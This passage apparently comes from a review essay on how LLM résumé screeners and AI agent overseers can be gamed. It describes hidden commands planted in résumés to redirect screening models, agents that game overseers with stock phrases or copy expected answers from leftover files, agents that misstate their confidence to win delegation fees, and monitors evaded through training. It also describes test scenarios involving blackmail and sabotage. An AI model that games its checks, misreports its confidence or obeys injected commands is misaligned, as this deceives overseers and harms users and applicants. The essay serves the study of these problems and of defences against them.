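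The evidence that a model prefers its own writing to another model's is weaker. With the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Llama 3.3 showed little preference either way. Applicants may therefore gain more from using any good model than from guessing which one the employer uses. Xu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they never asked a model to compare a human summary with one written by another model. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that evaluators favour cover letters written by some models, regardless of how good the candidate is.

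Xu and colleagues estimated the effect on hiring by simulating shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model doing the screening. The model shortlisted four of these ten entries. Entries with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human summaries, depending on the occupation. The gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

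These figures describe pools in which humans wrote half of the summaries. If every applicant used the same model, nobody would gain an advantage from it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have stronger or weaker preferences.

Two changes reduced the bias. Telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text lowered the gap from 79 points to 30 for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Letting each large model vote alongside two small models that had little preference for their own writing lowered the gap to between 23 and 30 points. However, the two small models can outvote the large one, so an employer would need to check that the panel can still tell strong candidates from weak ones.

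### The same facts in different words

Even changes that nobody intends as gaming can alter the result. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and prepared five versions of each résumé: the original, one with padding, one with bullet points turned into paragraphs, one with the polish of AI writing, and one with the kind of damage that can occur when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts.

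Six small open models scored each résumé separately. The most accurate, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score 78% of the time. But changing the presentation changed its ranking of the two candidates in 29.6% of comparisons. For Mistral 7B, the second most accurate, the ranking changed in 41.4%.

Some of these changes corrected a wrong verdict, and about a fifth of the pairs consisted of equally qualified candidates, where a tiny difference in score can change the order without doing much harm. Larger models might also change their verdicts less often. A plain keyword-matching method changed its verdict in only 4% of comparisons, but it gave the stronger candidate a higher score less than half the time. That low rate is also partly due to the test, in which the rewritten résumés kept most of the original key phrases.

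How the employer puts the question also matters, because a model can evidently give a résumé a lower score for missing qualifications and still shortlist it. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Removing three required qualifications from a résumé lowered the models' scores out of 100 in at least 93% of the jobs. When the models could answer only yes or no, the same change made them less likely to shortlist the résumé in 14% to 86% of the jobs, depending on the model.

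An employer using scores needs to set a separate threshold for each model. Roy and colleagues found that the threshold that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73. When asked to compare two résumés, all four models favoured the second one they read, and two of them chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. An employer can avoid this order bias by scoring résumés one at a time, or reduce it by making each comparison in both orders.

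### What cover letters used to reveal

Even if a language model judged every letter perfectly, a good letter would still be weaker evidence about its sender than it used to be. Suppose a job is worth 10 units of effort to every applicant, and the employer considers only people who send a letter tailored to it. Writing one takes 6 units for someone who understands the work and 12 for someone who doesn't. Only people who understand the work will write, so sending a letter identifies them even if its content is uninformative. If applicants can use a language model to cut the effort to 1 unit, they will all send tailored letters, and the employer will learn nothing from receiving one.

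Economists call evidence a signal when it takes effort to produce. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how language models affected such signals on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. They compared coding jobs before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the particular job. The website also recorded how long workers took to apply after opening a job post.

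Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on each proposal, so even a small effort was informative.

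From March 2024 on, a one-standard-deviation increase in a proposal's grade was worth about $15. Comparing standard deviations understates the change, because the grades had become more spread out. Galdin and Silbert estimate that each extra point was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and about $3 afterwards. Well-tailored proposals also stopped predicting five-star ratings. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less well tailored.

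The time workers spent still predicted a five-star rating almost as strongly as before. But employers can't see that time, and if a website rewarded it, workers would soon leave job posts open while they did something else.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a whole were 4% worse off, even though they no longer had to spend time writing. More able workers tend to charge more, so they are hired less often when employers have to choose mainly on price.

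Employers came out ahead by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. They would therefore have little financial reason to restore the signal. The simulation probably exaggerates what had happened by 2024, since employers were still willing to pay something for a tailored proposal. It also leaves out other effects of language models, such as making workers more productive.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the AI writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Their data covered eight months and included 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so they could compare how results changed for workers with and without access. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

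Using the tool made letters much better tailored, and people whose earlier letters were poorly tailored gained the most. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.6 percentage points from an average of about 7%. That estimate is uncertain, and the effect faded after two months.

Across the market, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether it got a callback fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Workers had used the tool for only 17% of letters, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so they had reason to trust all tailored letters less. The tool may not account for the whole drop, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier and workers could use that too.

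The time workers spent editing the tool's drafts still carried a little of the old signal. Most workers sent the drafts almost unchanged. When the same worker spent longer editing, the chance of an offer rose by 0.31 percentage points per standard deviation of editing time, which is about half the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. Workers may have edited more when a job suited them, so this doesn't prove that editing caused the offers.

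### Keeping hidden text away from the model

An employer can deal with most hidden text by giving the language model only what a person would see on the page. This works for both keywords and commands, and nobody has to decide what the applicant intended. Comparing the visible text with the text extracted from the file also identifies suspicious résumés, but an employer shouldn't reject them automatically, because the false alarms that Zhang and colleagues found often came from decorative text or leftovers from file conversion.

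In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) recommends sending flagged résumés to a human reviewer and treating concealment itself as the warning sign, whatever the hidden text says. Barach tested a detector on 104 invented documents, 72 of which contained instructions to the screener. The detector caught every concealed instruction, even when the wording was unfamiliar. It missed four instructions, all in plain view, where a recruiter might read them.

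A second defence is to separate the applicant's text from the employer's instructions. The employer marks where the résumé begins and ends and tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence, never as instructions. Barach tested this on a simulated screener programmed to ignore any instruction inside the marked area, so separation was guaranteed to stop every attempt. In the same tests, filtering out suspicious text let 16.7% of attempts succeed.

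Roy and colleagues tested separation on four real models. Without protection, three of them often followed commands in a résumé. The best combinations of warnings and markings reduced compliance from about 96% to below 6%. A warning alone stopped every attempt they made on GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following commands even with a warning and a marker between all the words of the résumé. An employer therefore has to test the specific model it uses, and test again after an upgrade.

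The model's explanation is not a safeguard against manipulation. Roy and colleagues examined 93 cases in which a command from an applicant or an unauthorised employee reversed the decision. In all of them, the model's explanation had new faults, such as listing a qualification the applicant lacked. A recruiter who read only the explanation could easily approve the result.

Separation also doesn't protect against keywords, because the model is supposed to read them as evidence. Neither defence helps against a false claim in visible text, so the employer has to check such claims, as a bank checks payslips.

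### Giving every applicant a second ticket

Applicants who openly use a language model to improve their prose break no rule, but they may displace equally good applicants who have a worse model or none. Cohen, Hong and colleagues, in *Two Tickets Are Better Than One* (2025), propose that the employer correct for this by running every résumé through its own language model and considering the rewritten version together with the original.

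In an invented example, two equally qualified applicants would each score 64 with a résumé they wrote themselves, and the employer's threshold is 70. One has a good language model that raises the score to 72, and the other has none, so the employer would normally accept only the first. If the employer rewrites both résumés and counts the better version of each, the second applicant also reaches about 72. The first gains little from a second rewrite, so the employer accepts both. An unqualified applicant who starts at 58 reaches only 66, with or without the employer's help.

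Cohen, Hong and colleagues prove that the scheme can make hiring fairer and more accurate for an employer that wants to accept as many qualified people as possible and no unqualified ones. If the employer rewrites each résumé many times, the result no longer depends on which tools the applicant had.

The scheme gives everyone the same polish, but it can't restore the information that applicants' effort used to provide. The rewriting model may also add qualifications that the applicant doesn't have, so someone has to check the rewrite against the original. And if rewording shifts scores as unpredictably as Chen and Xiao found, taking the better of two scores gives unqualified applicants a second chance too. The employer would have to base its threshold on scores after rewriting, just as the bank bases its threshold on the scores it expects after applicants respond.

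### Evidence that is harder to produce

The other option is to rely less on prose, for example by asking applicants to do a sample of the work, but not every sample is hard to fake. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) lists both take-home assignments and cover letters among the materials that AI can inflate. In its model, applicants differ in quality and in how well they can manipulate what they submit, and the employer can observe neither. The employer therefore can't be sure whether a strong submission reflects quality or manipulation, which limits every possible way of screening, including ones that hire partly at random.

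A work sample done under supervision should be harder to manipulate, because the applicant can't have a language model do it. It also takes more of the employer's time, so it suits a shortlist better than a thousand applications. The employer would still have to make the first cut from résumés, with all the problems described above. If the job involves working with language models, the employer can allow them in the test, since using them well is part of what the test should measure. The employer would still need to check that the results predict job performance.

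After the AI tool arrived on Freelancer.com, employers relied more on workers' records. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's review score and callbacks rose by 5%. Reviews from past customers are harder to produce than a cover letter, but newcomers have none. If employers hire only people with good reviews, they will never find out which of the others are good. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after the release of ChatGPT, 84% of the workers who applied had never had a job through the website.

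## When the judged are AI agents

Companies use AI agents for long tasks such as writing software and reviewing contracts, and the agents can produce more work than people have time to check. *SpecBench* (2026) notes that coding agents write more code than any developer can review, which leaves automated tests as the main check. Often another language model, called an overseer, scores, approves or flags the agents' work.

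Here the overseer is in the bank's position, and its score is the decision rule. The features are whatever the overseer can see of an agent's work, such as the finished code or the agent's report of what it did. The outcome is whether the work does what the user needed. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) cites earlier research that treats training from human feedback as a leader–follower game, the kind the bank plays with its applicants.

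An agent can learn to game its overseer during training without ever planning to, because the algorithm repeatedly adjusts it towards whatever scored well. An agent can also plan while it works, and look for an easier way to a high score. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard programming problems nearly every model tested tried to find the answer instead of working it out, and argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training.

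### What carries over from banks and applicants

As with the bank, a rule that was accurate on past data can fail once subjects respond to it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this early on. They used one large reward model, a model trained to score answers, as a stand-in for human judgment, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models scored highly. True quality, as judged by the large model, rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best-scoring of n answers, true quality followed

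R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the agent's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at 1 with about 150 answers to choose from and drop to 0.66 with 60,000.

Random errors in the score can't explain the fall in quality. If the errors varied as much as true quality, and both followed a normal distribution, quality would still rise, by half as much as the score. Larger reward models and more training data both helped. These models all date from the GPT-3 era, but gaming produces the same rise and fall elsewhere.

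Other parts of the theory don't carry over so well. A threshold of 70 worked for the bank because each point cost applicants 1, but an AI agent can often raise its score with almost no effort. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes contract-review systems in which one model kept rewriting an agent's instructions to raise the agent's scores from an overseer. The rewriting model found that the overseer gave higher scores to explanations with certain stock phrases, and had the agent put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faults in contracts.

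AI agents also search for weaknesses much more widely than a loan applicant could. In another of Wahi's cases, a model was rewriting a code-scoring model's instructions to bring its scores closer to those of experts. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring model's replies became unreadable, so the surrounding software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for each one. Because 3 happened to be close to the experts' average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

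Overseers of AI agents rarely learn the true outcome of the work they judge. A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but a security flaw in a program written by an agent may stay hidden for years. The agent may also be more capable than its overseer, which then can't follow the work well enough to find the mistakes.

Training can also change an agent's goals. A bank's threshold affects what applicants do to get a loan, but it doesn't make them care more or less about repaying. When developers train an agent on an overseer's scores, they can shift its goals toward getting a high score or toward doing the task well. Developers therefore have a remedy that banks lack, but they also face an extra risk.

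### Two tasks and one measure

Even an agent that never fakes anything may neglect whatever the overseer doesn't measure. Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates it with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics fear that these teachers will drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

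Suppose a coding agent divides its effort between passing tests, t₁, and making the program secure, t₂, and the overseer can measure only t₁. The developer chooses a reward α for each unit of t₁. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the developer's gains from one more unit of each kind of effort. C is the burden of effort on the agent, and its subscripts mark second derivatives. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much security effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of testing effort. The numerator is therefore the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward when measurement is noisy (σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (r). It equals 1 if measurement is exact.

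For example, suppose the agent puts 2 units of effort into each task when it gets no reward, and gives up half a unit of security for every extra unit of testing. A unit of testing is worth 1 to the developer. The table shows the total value of the agent's work for different values of a unit of security.

| Reward per unit of testing | Testing | Security | Total if security is worth 1 | Total if security is worth 2 | Total if security is worth 3 |
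|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If a unit of security is worth 2, rewarding tests achieves nothing, and the formula gives a best reward of zero even though the overseer measures testing perfectly. If it is worth 3, every increase in the reward makes the work worse. If it is worth 1, the formula gives a reward of 0.5, which is lower than the table alone would suggest because the formula also includes the burden of the extra effort.

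The effect of rewarding the measured task also depends on the sign of C₁₂. If work on one task makes the other easier, the reward improves both, just as honest studying raised both the test and homework marks in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when two tasks compete for a worker's attention and one is essential but unmeasured, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. This assumes the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it between the tasks as instructed. For an AI agent, that willingness has to come from earlier training.

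They also show that an employer should group tasks by how easy they are to measure, giving the measurable ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. A developer could similarly train one agent to pass tests and have another, which gets no reward for passing them, review the code for security. The theory was about human employees, so this would need testing with AI agents.

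### Whether gaming is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI and conclude that gaming, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking, is unavoidable. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
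4. The agent has limited resources.
5. When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the number of pairs of tools.

The main result uses the first four. Let wᵢ be the developer's weight on quality i, and rᵢ the weight that the evaluation gives it. The agent then acts as though quality i had a weight of

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

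The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent responds to the evaluation rather than to the developer's real goals. Unmeasured qualities lose the most weight relative to measured ones, so the agent never puts more effort into them than the developer would want, and usually puts in less.

This proves that some distortion exists, but it may be tiny. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the overseer measures only one of them, and all the weights are 1. The agent has 100 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The developer would prefer the agent to split its effort evenly.

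| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Total quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 23% |

Wang and Huang's second axiom is open to doubt, although they say that nobody working on the problem should be able to deny their axioms. The axiom is only that the evaluation compresses many qualities into fewer numbers, but the proof also requires some qualities to have no effect on the score. A single number that weighted every quality as the developer does would satisfy the axiom and cause no distortion. Wang and Huang answer that a single score can push an agent in only one direction, but that is enough if the direction is right. Most real overseers do miss something important, so the result probably applies to them, but developers can find and fill some of those gaps.

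The result also requires λ to be above zero, which isn't one of the axioms. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the result is weaker when the same effort improves both measured and unmeasured qualities.

They suggest predicting where an agent will game the evaluation by dividing the agent's weight on each quality by the developer's weight. They read a ratio below 1 as a sign that the agent will neglect that quality, but the example shows that this can be wrong. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation's weight on the measured quality falls from 1 to 0.9, the ratio for that quality is 0.95, but the agent still spends 78 of its 100 units on it. A developer should compare the ratios with each other instead of with 1.

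The fifth axiom supports a second claim, that agents with more tools will game more. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would then cover 91% of the qualities with ten tools, but 10% with 100. If each of the 100 tools interacts with only four others, though, there are 300 qualities, and the evaluation could cover them all.

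Wang and Huang's proof doesn't establish their conclusion that gaming gets worse without limit as coverage shrinks. With 101 equally important qualities, only one measured, and λ still at 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.5%, because the agent spreads nearly all its effort evenly over the other 100. The loss would be larger if the reward for the measured quality were much stronger.

They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start making its work harder to evaluate, but say they haven't proved it.

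### Agents that misstate their confidence

An overseer or user often has to rely on an agent's own report of how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then either delegates the task or does it personally, and has to delegate to learn whether the agent can do it.

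Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium when the game lasts two rounds. If users believed that every agent was honest, they would blame a failure on bad luck. An agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without harming its reputation.

Researchers tested a language model in the agent's role, across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the importance of future fees. They told the model its true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentive rather than poor self-knowledge. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. It bluffed less than the theory predicted, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

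In an invented example, a finished task is worth 10 to the user, doing it personally takes effort worth 6, and the agent charges 2. Half of the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Without the agent, the user gains 4 per task. With an honest agent, the user delegates only the easy tasks and gains 5.5 on average. If the agent bluffs on 56% of the hard tasks and the user delegates those too, the average drops to 4.66, so the user loses more than half the benefit of having an agent.

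Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help this user, because about 68% of the tasks that come with a confident report still succeed. That is enough to make delegating worthwhile, but the user can no longer tell from the report which tasks will fail. From the behaviour they measured, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the agent reported would still suffer 71% of that loss.

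In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and had to estimate its chances of being right. It was already overconfident when simply asked for an estimate, and the game made it more overconfident.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between stated confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
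| Accuracy when it reported confidence of at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

These experiments used one model and simulated the user with a formula. The model also had a stated reason to win fees, so the results show how it behaves under that incentive but not how often agents in ordinary use have one. Arghal and colleagues point out that such an incentive can arise unintentionally, because training on human feedback can reward an agent for keeping users engaged.

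### Training on the test

Developers who train an agent on the same kind of cases they use to test it can accidentally produce something like gaming. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the misconduct.

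| Added training data | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, with good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on cases like those in the test reduced its misconduct on the test but not in separate automated audits. After this training, a good test result was no longer much evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere.

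The advice conversations in the last row worked better. The user faced the dilemma and the model only advised, so these conversations looked quite unlike the tests. They reduced misconduct on the tests just as much with a fraction of the text, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of the audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misconduct rate was 19%.

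In Wang and Huang's terms, the advice seems to have lowered λ, and a lower λ improves behaviour that nobody measures. This result is encouraging, but the audits are also a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the method works, and they don't claim that it would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if other parts of its training encouraged that.

### Stricter scoring

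Making a score stricter, as the bank did by raising its threshold, won't stop agents from gaming it if they can add stock phrases with no effort. They can use as many as any threshold requires.

Stricter scoring of the qualities the overseer already measures can also worsen neglect of the others. In the example with two qualities and λ = 0.5, doubling the reward for the measured quality raises its share of effort from 80% to 90% and the loss of quality from 5% to 11%.

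Rewriting the overseer's instructions may not help much either. Wahi tried over six rounds to bring an overseer's scores for 54 collections of code closer to reference scores. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score limits and checking steps left the share of exact matches at 43% to 46%, no better than the initial 46%. In the sixth round, Wahi had the overseer give its reasons before its score instead of after, and the share rose to 52%.

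That is only three more matches than at the start, so the gain could be due to chance. Also, a model calibrated on human scores for 15 of the 54 collections produced the reference scores for the other 39. Asking for the reasons first takes so little effort that it is still worth trying. The other changes failed, which is better evidence that detailed instructions alone won't fix an overseer.

### Retraining the overseer

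A developer can collect examples of gaming, label them correctly and retrain the overseer. But like the bank's retraining, this can settle on a stable but poor rule. It may also never settle, because agents that can change their work with almost no effort respond strongly to every new version of the overseer.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a prover–verifier game, in which the developer trains a prover and a verifier together. The prover learns to produce correct answers, and the verifier learns to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, including those designed to look right. Like a strategy-robust rule, the verifier is therefore trained on responses to its own decisions. But this training requires someone to know which answers are correct, which is easier in mathematics than in legal advice.

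More labels help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extend Gao and colleagues' work by asking how much true quality a developer can gain from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They find that the gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where K limits how far training may move the agent from its original behaviour. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. If the developer lets the agent move further than the data can support, the extra optimisation risks making its answers worse. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

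This limit applies when the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing which answers are good or how the agent will respond. New comparisons that target the agent's latest tricks may be more useful, but they have to be correct. In one of Wahi's systems, a software fault marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the overseer counted this as an error, and the rewriting model removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

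Retraining can also hide a problem instead of solving it, because agents trained against a monitor can learn to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

### Checking outcomes instead of reports

Outcomes, like causal features, are harder to game than reports because the agent has to do the work to change them. A developer can run the program instead of reading the agent's description of it. In about fifty rounds of rewriting, Wahi's fixed checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. They reversed six of these after the agent's measured performance fell, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

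Outcome checks can also make confident reports more honest. In the delegation example, suppose the agent can report only a 90% or a 30% chance of success, and it pays a penalty of

4 × (reported chance − result)²,

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it bluffs on a hard task, it earns the fee of 2 but pays an average penalty of 2.28, so it does better to report 30% and lose the job. On an easy task, an honest report of 90% brings an average penalty of only 0.36, so the agent still wants the work. Economists call such penalties proper scoring rules. As Arghal and colleagues note, they can fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision, so the penalty has to outweigh the fee. It also has to affect the agent, either through its training or through how often people use it.

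An agent being tested must not have access to the expected answers. In Wahi's early tests, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, and some copied the expected answers from them. In one contract test, they got all 47 cases right, while the same system got 68.1% right without access to files.

Even a check of actual outcomes usually covers only some of what matters. A program can pass all its tests and still be insecure, which is another case of the multitask problem. Outcomes that take years to appear are of little use for training an agent that its developer will replace in months.

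### Hidden and random checks

If agents learn to satisfy the checks they can see, a developer can hide other checks. *SpecBench* gives coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features in more realistic ways. The strongest agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

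*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of gaming, on the grounds that an agent that had built what the specification asked for would pass both sets. But a gap can also appear when an agent tries honestly and fails at the harder combinations. Smaller models had larger gaps, which fits either explanation. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate quality, but a less reliable guide to the cause.

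A trap can distinguish gaming from honest failure. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants weaknesses in 89 programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent exploits one. Wahi plants cases that no honest agent could pass, because the recorded answer is wrong. A perfect score then shows that the agent has found the answers. The idea came from a contract test that mistakenly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that copied the answers gave the same wrong answer for that case.

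Hidden test sets have to be large enough to be informative. Wahi's largest set had 100 cases, 19 of them hidden. After one round of improvements, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. The hidden pass rate rose by only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test could move a result by one case, so the gain may not reflect real progress. Most of the other hidden sets had four to eight cases.

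A developer can also have experts thoroughly check a random sample of an agent's ordinary work. If the agent fakes 1% of its work, 100 random checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one fake, and 300 have a 95% chance, provided the experts recognise any fake they check. As with a bank's audits, the penalty for getting caught must outweigh what the agent gains by faking. For an AI agent, that penalty might be a lower reward in training or replacement by another model.

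These checks stop working once developers optimize agents for them. If a developer keeps choosing the version of an agent that does best on the hidden tests, the agent will gradually fit those tests, even if it never sees them. The developer should therefore replace the hidden tests from time to time and keep some that are never used for training or for choosing between versions.

### Peer prediction

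When nobody can check the outcome and the overseer is weaker than the agents, a developer can compare the agents' answers. A simple vote would reward agents for saying whatever they expect the majority to say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other agents' answers.

Several agents answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely agent t's answer is, first without seeing agent s's answer and then after seeing it. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. Agent s scores

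log P(answer of t | answer of s) − log P(answer of t),

and its final score combines the results for every other agent and every expert.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and each agent independently gets it right 90% of the time. Two honest agents agree 82% of the time. An agent scores log(0.82/0.5), or about 0.49, for agreeing with another agent and log(0.18/0.5), or about −1.02, for disagreeing. The table shows an agent's average score if the other agents are honest.

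| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives its honest answer | 0.22 |
| Always says yes | −0.26 |
| Says the opposite of what it believes | −0.75 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the agents and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related. No agent then gains by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If beliefs differ, a varied pool of agents and experts can still make honesty nearly optimal, but it may have to be very large. Their formula requires about 1,500 agents and as many experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1, assuming moderate values for how much beliefs differ and how much one answer reveals about another.

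Their experiments used far smaller groups. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to deceive from 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on pairs of answers, one with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. The scores came from four copies of a model, one of them instructed to lie, and one expert with 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary overseer, even one with 7 billion parameters.

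They also tested how well each method distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary overseer, the overseer did worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold, and it became more resistant to deception as the difference grew. But it takes more computing. Comparing two models on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor, while an ordinary overseer needs 10 to 30 hours to judge one model.

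The main weakness is collusion, which the theorems don't cover. In the yes-or-no example, if every agent always says yes, each scores 0.49 instead of 0.22 as long as the expert expects honest answers. If the expert came to expect a yes every time, the answers would earn nothing. The proof assumes that experts have accurate expectations, but a small model that nobody retrains may not adjust. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes without colluding, and peer prediction can then reward those mistakes.

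In the experiments, the lying agents had either been instructed to lie or trained on false answers, and the researchers could check the answers afterwards. Nobody yet knows how well peer prediction would work on long projects, where two good agents may write quite different programs, or against agents that had learned to game it.
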